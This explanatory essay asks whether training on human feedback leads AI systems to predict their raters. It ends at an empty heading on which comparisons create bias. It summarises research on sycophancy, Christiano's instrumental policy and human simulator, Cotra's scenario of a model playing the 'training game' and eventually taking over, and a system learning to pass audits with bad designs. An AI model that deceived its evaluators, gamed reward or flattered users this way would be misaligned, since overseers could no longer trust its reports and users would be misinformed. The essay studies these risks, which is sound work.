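# Does training on human feedback teach AI systems to model their evaluators?

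## How AI systems are trained on feedback, and what does the judging

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized its standard form. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) calls it the central method for fine-tuning the most advanced language models.

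Training on human feedback is appealing because judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. Someone who could not write a good summary of a long article, or state a rule for what makes a summary good, can often say which of two summaries is better. The method also proved powerful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system fine-tuned on human feedback, to those of much larger models without that training.

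But the training rewards approval, and people can approve of a false answer. Some researchers conclude that RLHF favours systems that predict approval well, and so builds models of people into them. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what happens during training and on what does the judging.

### The training, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why summer is hotter than winter and adds, "I think it's because the Earth is closer to the Sun then." This belief is common but wrong. Summer is hotter because the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere faces the Sun more directly for half the year. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter.

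Before anyone gives feedback, the developer pretrains a network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any passage the way human writing tends to go. Some of that writing explains summer by the tilt of Earth's axis, but it also includes forum threads in which one person explains it by Earth's distance from the sun and the next person agrees. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on example answers that people wrote, so that it replies to questions instead of just continuing the text. At this point the model has a *base policy*, a distribution over the answers it might give. If a hundred users sent the question about summer, perhaps seventy would get a correction and thirty agreement.

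The developer next collects human judgements by sampling two answers to the same question and showing them to a rater, whose job is to pick the better answer in each pair. For example, answer A might tell the user they are right and add some detail about elliptical orbits, while answer B explains the tilt and says that distance is not the cause. Casper and colleagues note that, for InstructGPT, OpenAI reported that about half of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were between 25 and 34 years old, and that it selected raters for agreement with its own researchers. Developers often pay by the example, which gives raters a reason to hurry.

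The last stage of training needs far more verdicts than people could supply, so the developer trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answer a rater would choose. The reward model takes a question $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number, $R(x,y)$. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual fitting rule, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

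$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(R(x,A) - R(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a wider gap means a more confident prediction. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. If six raters in ten picked the agreeing answer about summer, the fitted gap would be about 0.4 in favour of agreeing. The formula has no term for the Earth's orbit, so the facts affect the scores only to the extent that raters knew them and chose accordingly. Because the same network fits choices on many questions, a preference for agreement in raters' choices about diets or history can raise the score of an agreeing answer about astronomy.

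Finally the developer trains the chatbot itself. The system answers a question, the reward model scores the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the system near its starting point. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the system in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the base policy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution of answers has drifted from the second. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. With a high price the system stays close to its old habits, and with a low one it goes wherever the reward model's scores are highest. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes the outcome as a balance, struck separately for each question, between more reward and less deviation;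 that balance has an exact formula, which fixes how far a slight bias among raters can spread. In the example the direction is already plain. Agreement started at thirty answers in a hundred and carries the higher score, so it becomes more frequent.

Laboratories use different training methods. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the system directly on the rated pairs, without a separate reward model. This removes a stage, but the signal still comes from the raters' choices. RLHF in production is also rarely a single pass. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers keep revising the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models. Later raters may therefore be judging a system that earlier raters' choices have already shaped.

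### Four kinds of evaluator

The *evaluator* is whatever assigns the score in training, and *approval* is its verdict on an output. The four kinds of evaluator are human raters, reward models, AI judges and fixed programs.

An *AI judge* is a language model that scores another model's outputs, usually against written instructions. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, an early version of the idea, these were a list of principles. An AI judge told to "mark down answers that leave a factual error in the question uncorrected" would probably give answer A a low score, provided that it gets the astronomy right itself. A fixed program applies a set check, such as comparing the chatbot's answer with a stored one ("axial tilt"), running code against tests, or passing a mathematical proof to a proof checker. Researchers call the resulting score a *verifiable reward*. A *grader* is any automated evaluator,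 whether a reward model, an AI judge or a program.

Reward models and AI judges are both networks that output a preference, but they get their standards from different places. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes reward models as trained on millions of human judgements, so nobody can simply read off what they reward. An AI judge applies criteria that a person wrote and can edit, but developers have usually checked those criteria against only a small sample of human preferences.

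To find out what two of their reward models had learned, Sodhi and colleagues trained a language model to write scoring instructions, and rewarded it when an AI judge following those instructions made the same choices as the reward model. The first reward model was trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. The best instructions for imitating it listed several apparent biases, including "Taking the user's premise as valid rather than questioning it" and a confident tone that confirms the user's hint, which is almost exactly what happened with the summer question. The second was trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, and its instructions put more weight on accuracy and on not inventing things. The comparison is a little loose, because the two groups judged different questions and the instructions for the first model reproduced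 only about 76 per cent of its choices. Still, it suggests that what a reward model favours depends heavily on whose choices it was trained on.

All four kinds of evaluator are used to train current systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company uses workers from outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to the same document, the grader in a reinforcement learning task may be a language model or a deterministic reward, meaning a fixed rule. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (October 2026) also mentions an automated system that graded Claude's coding work during training.

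Several sources describe how OpenAI trains its models. Sodhi and colleagues call reward models the predominant mechanism in RLHF. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason, and lists changes to the grading among its improvements to the model's alignment. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), an outside assessment of an OpenAI report, says that graders in some of the recent training were language models that read a transcript and produced scores that contributed to the reward.

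Other companies publish less detail, but what they publish is consistent with this. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) refers to reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers an older model, lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each evaluator contributes to a finished system's behaviour. A chatbot's manner may come mostly from human preferences and its coding mostly from test programs, but that is a guess. Still, "human feedback" now seems to describe only part of the feedback used in training.

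### Approval and what people want

When someone asks an AI system why summer is hot, they want to know the actual reason. A rater who compares two answers to that question records only which one looked better to them in the time they had, given what they believed about the Earth's orbit.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), an essay that urges caution about AI designs built on models of people, distinguishes people's *actual preferences* from *procedures for evaluating preferences*. Actual preferences are what people want on reflection, which they may not fully know themselves. The procedures include asking for approval and checking what looks good with limited information and limited time to think. RLHF has access only to the procedures, and it uses several in sequence. The rater's choice stands in for what the user wants, the reward model's score stands in for the rater's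 choice, and the chatbot trains on that score.

A more optimistic description of the same arrangement comes from statistics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats people's choices as noisy, partial observations of an underlying utility function, a hidden measure of how desirable each behaviour really is. On that description, RLHF is a measurement problem, but taking more measurements corrects only some of the errors. If raters sometimes click the wrong button, the slips cancel out over thousands of pairs. If a large share of raters believe that the Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons, a thousand more of them will make the same choice for the same reason, and training on those choices will only reinforce the error in the reward model. Casper and colleagues use a similar formalism, in which a person's desires fit some reward function and their feedback includes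 random noise, and they warn that it departs from reality in several ways.

The gap can also arise when no one is misinformed. Sodhi and colleagues examined a reward model trained on raters' comparisons of how web pages looked. It gave the higher score to a page with a stronger visual layout and broken buttons. The raters may have had excellent taste in layouts, but people who want a web page generally want its buttons to work, and the comparisons had hardly measured whether they did.

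### Human models and evaluator models

A *human model* is information inside a system that lets it predict what people believe, want or will approve. An *evaluator model* is information that lets the system predict what its evaluator will reward. Neither term implies that the system reasons about anyone in words or aims to please them.

RLHF includes one human model by design, the reward model. It closely resembles Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model, a highly accurate machine-learning model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes. The reward model is separate from the chatbot, and developers do not normally ship it with the product. The dispute is over what ends up inside the chatbot.

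A system can have a human model without having an evaluator model. Given a few words of context, a language model fresh from pretraining can finish a sentence about the seasons as an astronomer would or as a mistaken schoolchild would, so it contains plenty of information about what people believe. Suppose its developer then starts training it on programming tasks, and the scoring program happens to give extra credit for list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python. The system can't predict this quirk from what it knows about people's beliefs, and has no other way to predict it until it has received some rewards. In July 2026, OpenAI used the same quirk in an experiment, training a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions while another party, such as the user or the company's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. This design makes sense only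 if information about what the grader rewards is separate from information about what people want.

In the reverse case, a system learns to cross randomly generated mazes, and a program awards a point for each exit reached. After enough mazes, the system can predict very well which moves will earn the point, though it has had no contact with people and no text or video to learn from. Kumar and Garrabrant judge that an AI trained in a generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. They add that even abstract puzzles carry a little information about whoever designed them, so the maze system would have almost no human model rather than none at all.

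When the evaluator is a human rater, modeling the evaluator means modeling a person, though only to predict which answer that person will pick. Modeling a reward model overlaps less with modeling people. Its scores mostly track people's choices, but they also reflect quirks of the data and the fitting, and a system that predicted the scores perfectly would have learned those quirks too.

This is harder to settle with language models than with mazes. Language models learn a great deal about people in pretraining, before any feedback, so finding a model of people inside a chatbot does not show that feedback put it there. The question is whether rewarding a system for approval makes it predict its evaluator and answer accordingly, even where that departs from what is true or good. If it does, how much of its model of people comes from the feedback, and would replacing the human rater with an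 AI judge or a fixed program remove the pressure to do this?

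## The argument that rewarding approval rewards predicting the evaluator

Between 2019 and 2022, several AI safety researchers argued that training for approval pushes a system towards predicting its evaluator. They wrote before the release of ChatGPT, mostly about systems that did not exist yet, and each supplied a part of the argument. Assembled, it has five premises:

1. Training scores a system's outputs by the evaluator's approval, and makes approved outputs more likely.
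2. In some cases the evaluator approves of a false or bad output over a true or good one.
3. In those cases, a system that predicts the evaluator scores higher than a system that gets the answer right.
4. Predicting the evaluator well takes an evaluator model.
5. Training finds policies that use one.

If all five hold, rewarding approval favours systems that choose their answers by predicting what the evaluator will approve of. When the evaluator is a person, those predictions draw on a model of people.

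The first premise only restates how the training works. The second is hard to dispute, because a rater who thinks the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer will approve of a false explanation of the seasons. Raters can also be wrong about how to get what they want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), observe that reward functions often mix people's ends with their beliefs about the best means. Suppose a rater wants to sleep better and mistakenly believes that a glass of wine before bed helps. The rater may prefer a bedtime routine that includes the wine, and training will then favour answers that recommend it.

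The fourth premise almost follows from the definition of an evaluator model, but such a model can need very little information. A system that habitually agrees with users predicts many raters fairly well, though this habit contains almost no information about any of them. Most of the dispute is therefore about the third and fifth premises.

### When predicting the rater pays

Suppose a rater judges a system's answers to 1,000 yes/no questions, approves every answer that matches the rater's own belief, and is wrong about 100 of the questions. A truthful system that knows all the answers earns 900 approvals. A system that could predict the rater's belief every time would earn 1,000, by giving the wrong answer to those 100 questions.

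This works only if the errors are predictable. Suppose instead that the rater knows every answer but clicks the wrong button one time in ten, at random. On each question the true answer has a 90 per cent chance of approval and the false one a 10 per cent chance, so the system's best guess about what the rater will approve is the true answer. It can expect 900 approvals, the same as before, and predicting the rater earns it no more than that.

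Many real errors fall between these extremes. Perhaps the rater does badly on questions about nutrition but doesn't get all of them wrong. If $e$ is the chance that the rater prefers the false answer to a recognizable kind of question, then switching from the true answer to the false one changes the expected approvals by

$$e - (1 - e) = 2e - 1,$$

which is a gain only when $e$ is above one half. The table keeps the total at 100 expected errors and changes only where they fall.

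| Where the rater's errors fall | Truthful system | Best predictor of the rater |
|---|---|---|
| On 100 recognizable questions, wrong every time | 900 | 1,000 |
| On 125 recognizable questions, wrong 80% of the time | 900 | 975 |
| On 250 recognizable questions, wrong 40% of the time | 900 | 900 |
| Anywhere, at random | 900 | 900 |

In the third row, the system can identify exactly which questions the rater finds hard, but it still gains nothing by answering them falsely, because the rater judges each of them correctly more than half the time. So for yes/no approval, premise 3 holds only for predictable errors that the evaluator makes more than half the time.

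On the question about summer, six raters in ten pick the agreeing answer, so its expected approval is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the correct answer. A reward model turns this split into a fixed preference, because it favours the agreeing answer every time the question comes up. In principle, a system with enough practice could learn every mistake in the reward model.

A gain of at most 100 approvals in 1,000 can still matter, because on those 100 questions the truthful answer always scores lower than the false one, and training adjusts the system's answers to those questions too. How far the false answers spread depends on how score and falsehood vary together among the answers the system already gives.

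### Two policies with the same training record

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper, named the kind of system that premise 3 describes. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), he imagines a developer who trains an AI system to make money and to answer questions about what is going on, such as why someone has just wired $1,000 into the developer's account. The developer trains it on questions that people can answer reliably and hopes it will answer harder ones just as well.

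Under the *intended policy*, the system states what it has worked out about the world. A system following the *instrumental policy* instead gives whatever answer will score well, so it gives good answers only as long as good answers score well.

Christiano feared that training would produce the instrumental policy for two reasons. The first is premise 3, that the instrumental policy scores better if the training data contain predictable errors. The second supports premise 5. A trading system already has to predict people, so it could reuse that machinery to predict how a person would answer, whereas translating its own knowledge into ordinary language might take new machinery. Language models seem an even clearer case, because pretraining teaches them to predict what people write.

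Later that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrated the contrast with a hypothetical case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A second network, the *reporter*, reads the first network's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People watch the video and provide the answers used to train the reporter.

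The developers want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which reports what the predicting network has inferred. They might get a *human simulator* instead, which reports what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that looks right on camera, and the predicting network's state reflects the swap, the direct translator reports a theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

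The two may be impossible to tell apart during training, because the developers choose cases that people can judge. Both then score equally well, and the outcome depends on which one the learning process reaches more easily. If the people who label the videos make a systematic mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues write that avoiding this in some sense "requires zero systematic error".

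They are fairly hopeful that developers could get close enough. A developer could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, have an AI critic point out how that person might be mistaken, and recheck the few examples that most strongly favour the human simulator. The more data the reporter needs, the cleaner it must be. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn honest reporting, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will do, but if it takes a billion, the error rate must be around one in a billion. They also note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, expects trouble here from sufficiently powerful systems, because the best possible predictor of the labels will always take account of the person who wrote them.

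The vault case makes premise 5 somewhat less dependent on premise 3, because even with flawless labels, the scores would not favour the honest reporter.

### How a system would learn about its raters

*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on many kinds of task. Cotra argues that Alex would "play the training game", making its behaviour look as desirable as possible to Magma's researchers while knowingly disregarding their intentions whenever those conflicted with getting reward.

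The essay gives the fullest account of where the information in premise 4 would come from. Alex can learn from feedback what raters look for, what they understand and which biases they have. It can also read about machine learning, and a model that does machine-learning research has to understand how people train models like itself. Magma would probably also tell Alex that it is a model in training, because knowing this makes Alex a better assistant. Cotra compares Alex to an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect essay grades.

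Whole institutions can share an error. Cotra suggests that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably have earned more reward by lying about this than by reporting it. In the 1,000-question example, this would mean that nearly every available rater was wrong about the same questions, so hiring more raters wouldn't help. In the essay's milder examples, a system might earn more reward by seeming hard-working or by focusing on the parts of a task that raters notice.

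Penalizing deceptive answers as developers find them may not remove the incentive to deceive, because training moves towards whatever now scores highest, which may be deception that developers are less likely to find. Cotra argues that honesty can at best score as well as playing the training game, and only if training contains no case in which the system could realize that dishonesty would score higher.

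Cotra grants that in the laboratory this would do limited harm, since students, consultants and advertisers do much the same. The essay's larger conclusion, that AI systems would eventually take over, rests on further assumptions about how capable Alex becomes and how little Magma does to prevent it. The five premises don't depend on those assumptions. Cotra also wrote that the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game, so the essay was a forecast. Researchers can now measure whether later systems seek reward in this way.

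### An audit that the system has studied

The earliest of these arguments concerned a developer's ability to check a system's work. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AI system to design the mass transit network for a new city. The developers first try it on invented city data, and it produces reasonable-looking designs with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the developers should now use the system for the real city.

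Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the system's transit designs more if it had produced them without modeling people. It would then know mostly about transit, and a design that impressed the reviewers would probably have impressed them because it was good. A system that models people can also impress reviewers by working out what they like. Their verdict is then no longer an independent audit, because the designs already reflect information about how people judge.

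An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20 per cent of a system's designs are good, and the audit passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 180 good and 80 bad ones pass, so 69 per cent of the designs that pass are good. Now suppose the system has learned what passes the audit, and 60 per cent of its bad designs pass. The same 180 good designs pass, along with 480 bad ones, so only 27 per cent of the designs that pass are good.

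The reviewers are still careful, and to them the system seems to have improved, since 660 of its designs now pass instead of 260. But passing now multiplies the odds that a design is good by only 1.5, down from nine. Modeling people could also make the designs better, for instance if the system understands where passengers want to go. However, the share of good designs would have to rise from 20 per cent to 60 per cent before 69 per cent of the passed designs were good again.

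Avoiding human models does not solve the problem completely. When developers reject a bad design, debug the system and try again, they too favour designs that get past the audit. Kumar and Garrabrant call this *outer-loop* optimization, and call the optimization inside the training itself *in-loop*. They consider outer-loop optimization the weaker of the two, and the invented numbers help to show why. Suppose that the developers of a system that has not learned the audit keep asking for new designs until one passes. Every attempt has the same odds, so a pass is as strong evidence as it was before, and the design they end up with is still good 69 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts do make them more likely to end up with a bad design. The chance is 31 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for a single attempt, which would usually have left them with no design at all.

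Debugging can do more damage than this, especially if the developers fix only the faults they happened to notice. But they might debug a system only a few dozen times, each time making a crude change based on a few verdicts. A training run can apply millions of verdicts, and each update moves the system's parameters directly towards what the evaluator approved. Under that pressure, the share of bad designs that pass could plausibly rise from 10 per cent to 60.

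Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material. The higher such a student scores, the less the score reflects what the student knows. The comparison also suggests a limit to the worry, because past tests help only if the next one resembles them. The audit is more independent if the auditors know things that the training raters did not, or if they run a traffic simulation instead of relying on their impressions.

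### Honesty might be easier to learn

Many machine-learning researchers doubt premise 5. Christiano reports that in his seven years of conversations with them, a large fraction of the optimists seemed to expect that some strategy would make models report their beliefs honestly once they were smart enough. One reason for optimism is that a liar has to keep track of both what is true and what to say, while an honest speaker only has to keep track of what is true. Honesty is simpler in this respect, so training might produce it if training tends to find simple solutions.

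In the *Appendices* to the 2022 essay, Cotra replies that this might decide the matter if honesty scored almost as well as the training game, but expects honesty to score considerably worse because raters have large blind spots. People also find lying difficult, but they do it when the stakes are high enough, as undercover agents do.

The optimists also hope that a system will learn early in training, while it is still bad at deception, that deception gets caught. They hope it will then keep an aversion to deception, much as most children who learn not to steal become adults who don't steal. Cotra doubts that the aversion would survive consistent rewards for deception. The comparison with children is also imperfect, since a pretrained model may have been trained on many papers about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins.

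These replies rely on premise 3. When the labels are clean and the policies score equally, the argument depends on which policy is simpler, and that could be either one. The vault's predicting network might represent the world in terms very different from ours, so mapping its internal state onto a concept like "diamond" could be more complex than simulating a person who looks at a screen.

Researchers have tried to make training favor honesty. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one family of proposals for the vault problem that would reward reporters whose answers vary more or are more sensitive to changes in the predicting network's state. The center's counterexample is a human simulator that uses that state as a random seed to pick one of the stories a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers vary as the proposals require but are no more honest than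 before.

But these are worst cases, which the researchers deliberately look for. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that even the simple training strategy would produce an honest reporter. None of these essays includes measurements of which policy a real network learns, so premise 5 is mostly conjecture where scores tie. It is much stronger where predictable errors give the evaluator model a better score.

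### Better raters and more varied ones

Developers can also weaken premise 3 directly by hiring better raters. If a rater is wrong on 10 questions in 1,000 instead of 100, a predictor can gain only 10 extra approvals. Cotra considers a more ambitious version in which Alex talks with third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then with sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge it, and so on. The hope is that Alex would learn to always expect a better-informed judge, and so always tell the truth. Cotra replies that Magma can't supply better-informed judges forever, and that Alex would know this. Alex could treat every answer as if the best available judges would read it, and exploit only the errors that even they make.

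That reply leaves the incentive in place but substantially weakens the argument. With fewer predictable errors, dishonesty scores higher than honesty on fewer questions, and if honesty is at all simpler, a small enough gain in score may not outweigh that advantage.

Another hope is that the errors of different raters will cancel out. Suppose the raters come from three equally large groups, and each group is wrong about a different 100 questions. On any disputed question, two raters in three know the truth, so a system that can't tell who will judge its answer does best by answering truthfully. But if the wording of a question reveals the rater's group, the system can earn all 1,000 approvals again. Cotra expects capable systems to pick up such cues, and adds that some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone.

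### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected to the idea that a system trained on reward will come to want reward. Turner describes reward as a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's ability to recognize trash, pick it up and put it away, but they strengthen a tendency to think about the button only if such thoughts were already helping to produce the behaviour. Even if the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button.

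Turner also disputes the claim that training produces systems that pursue reward because it selects for systems with high reward. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of an organism's genes, but did not produce organisms that aim for it. And if a system gets reward exactly when it reaches some goal, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal.

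This is a good objection to the view that reward-trained systems must care about reward above all, but the five premises do not include that view. A human simulator only has to base its answers on a prediction about people, which doesn't require it to want anything. Turner's second point also depends on reward and goal coinciding, and premise 2 is about the cases where they don't. On the 100 questions that the rater gets wrong, truthful answers receive no reward, so training strengthens whatever produces the false ones.

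Still, Turner's view supports a more modest conclusion. The system could produce those false answers by repeating what most people believe, agreeing with whoever is asking, or working out what this particular rater thinks. Reward would strengthen any of these, and the first two are closer to habits than to theories about a rater. The selection argument doesn't establish which of them training will produce, and telling them apart takes experiments.

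Turner later added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of planning with a learned model of the environment. Proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm for RLHF, is one of them. The essay also sets aside the effects of language pretraining, which Turner had not yet tried to analyze. That is a large gap here because a pretrained language model has already read about graders and rewards, so it may already have thoughts about them that training could strengthen. Others disagree with Turner more broadly. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question posted in response, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle it.

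### Keeping the system ignorant of people

If predicting a rater takes information about people, developers might try to withhold that information from the system. Christiano considered this approach in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). A system that knew nothing about people would have no model of them to reuse, and might have to answer honestly instead. Christiano conceded that this would defeat his particular arguments that the problem is hard, but advised against relying on it.

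One of his doubts is that information about people leaks, because anything people have made shows something about how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. A system could build a partial model of people from this information, and might then settle on a policy somewhere between answering honestly and predicting people.

Hiding information also doesn't prevent a second way the system could reproduce human errors, which Christiano describes in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. The system's picture of the world may not contain concepts such as "tree". To answer a question about trees, it could generate observations from that picture, perhaps a video, and then infer what, in human terms, would explain them. When the video is misleading, the answer is wrong in the way a person's would be. The system can learn to do this without any prior knowledge of people,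 because the training answers contain enough information to infer how people describe the world.

Christiano's last doubt is that the method relies on security through obscurity, because it would be safe only as long as an increasingly sophisticated system failed to discover a fixed set of facts. He would rather make the training process too complex to predict by adding other machine-learning systems to it. He compares this to protecting a message with a secret key instead of hiding how the encryption works.

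In any case, the proposal comes too late for chatbots, which have already been through pretraining. It is more likely to work for systems that work on protein structures or chip layouts.

Keeping a system ignorant of people would also make it harder to oversee how it reasons. Feedback on results, such as comparing a predicted protein structure with a laboratory measurement, tells a system very little about people. Developers can also approve of or object to individual steps in its reasoning. This feedback is valuable because a system that has only its results checked may reach them by methods that nobody understands or would accept. But it also shows the system what people notice and find convincing, so developers who want a system to know nothing about people would have to do without most of it.

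In return, they would have a simpler thing to look for. If a system is supposed to know only physics, any sign that it is modeling people is a warning. If it is supposed to model people in order to help them, someone has to distinguish helpful modeling from manipulative modeling, and the two may look very similar from outside. Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should probably decide early whether a system will model people, because the modeling is worth doing only if it is done very well.

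Withholding human comments on a system's reasoning can keep it more ignorant of people, but it also leaves the reasoning unsupervised. How much ignorance this preserves depends on the task. A physics system could learn a great deal about people from such comments that it would never learn from the physics itself, so withholding them keeps it much more ignorant. A system that writes advertisements has to model people to do its job, so withholding comments would hide almost nothing from it.

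## How optimization enlarges a small bias in the raters

On the question about summer, the base policy agrees with the user 30 per cent of the time, and six raters in ten prefer the agreeing answer. Training will make agreement more common, but the rate could rise to 31 per cent or to 90. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what determines the size of the change. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or hinted at, and they exclude mistakes that the system would have made anyway.

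### How training reweights answers

In the RLHF objective, Shapira and colleagues write the price of drifting from the base policy as $1/\beta$, so their $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes for reward. This reverses the usual formula, in which $\beta$ is the price itself. A price of 0.2 is a $\beta$ of 5 in their notation. The policy that does best on this objective is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta R(x,y)}}{Z_x}$$

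Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Dividing by $Z_x$, the average weight under the base policy, makes the probabilities add up to one again. An answer the base policy would never give still has probability zero, so in this idealized picture training only moves probability among answers the system could already produce.

Now take any behaviour $g$ that one can measure in an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. Its average after training is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g\,e^{\beta R}]/Z_x$. Subtracting its average before training gives the paper's main theorem:

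$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta R}\big)}{Z_x}$$

A behaviour grows exactly when it covaries positively with the exponential weight among the base policy's answers, which means that answers showing more of the behaviour tend to have above-average weights. The theorem also applies to behaviours other than sycophancy. For example, if long answers tend to score higher, answers will get longer.

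### A worked example

Suppose raters choose agreement over correction 55 times in 100. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives a reward gap of $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2. For simplicity, let every agreeing answer score 0.2 and every correction score 0. At a $\beta$ of 5, an agreeing answer has a weight of about 2.7 and a correction a weight of 1. If the system agreed 30 per cent of the time before training, the odds of agreement rise from 30:70 to about 82:70, so it now agrees 54 per cent of the time. At a $\beta$ of 10, the weight of an agreeing answer is about 7.4, and agreement reaches 76 per cent.

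| Agreement before training | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 7% | 36% |

A system that copied the raters' choices would agree 55 per cent of the time. Optimization can push that rate much higher, because the higher-scoring answer keeps becoming more likely as $\beta$ rises, however small its margin.

In this example, only the product of the gap and $\beta$ matters. The six-in-ten split on the summer question gives a gap about twice as large, so agreement there already reaches 76 per cent at a $\beta$ of 5. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty for drifting by that constant. A value of $\beta$ therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

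The values in the table are plausible. One set of DPO runs, in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), used a KL penalty weight of 0.1, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 10. DPO trains directly on rated pairs, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that it aims at the same optimum if its assumptions about preferences hold. Real training only approximates that optimum, so the table shows the direction of training but not necessarily its end result.

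### Systems that are sure of the facts

The system that starts at 1 per cent has the same rewards and the same 2.7-fold increase in its odds, but at a $\beta$ of 5 it still corrects the user more than 97 times in 100. For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the theorem becomes

$$\text{change} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x}$$

where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing answers and corrections. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 for the system that starts at 30 per cent and about 0.01 for the one that starts at 1 per cent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification effectively disappears when the base policy is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes.

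That seems right for moderate optimization. At a $\beta$ of 20, though, even the confident system agrees 36 per cent of the time, so confidence only delays the drift.

The system's confidence also has to affect its answers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* presents evidence that a model can register internally that a claim is wrong and still agree with it. Such a model starts with a high rate of agreement, so its knowledge gives it little protection.

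### Averages and extremes

When optimization is weak, $e^{\beta R}$ is close to $1 + \beta R$, and the change in agreement is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the *mean reward gap*. This gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections, so agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, agreement in the example rises from 30 per cent to 30.4.

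Under strong optimization, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the average score of each kind of answer. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 0.2, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the other, which is very well put, scores 2. Corrections average only 0.02, so weak optimization favours agreement, which rises from 30 to 33 per cent at a $\beta$ of 1. At a $\beta$ of 5, the correction that scores 2 has a weight of about 22,000, and agreement falls to about half a per cent.

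A reward model might score corrections higher on average than answers that agree with the user, yet give an enormous score to a rare, especially persuasive answer that agrees. A developer who checks only the average scores would expect sycophancy to fall, but strong enough optimization would increase it.

### Which comparisons create the bias

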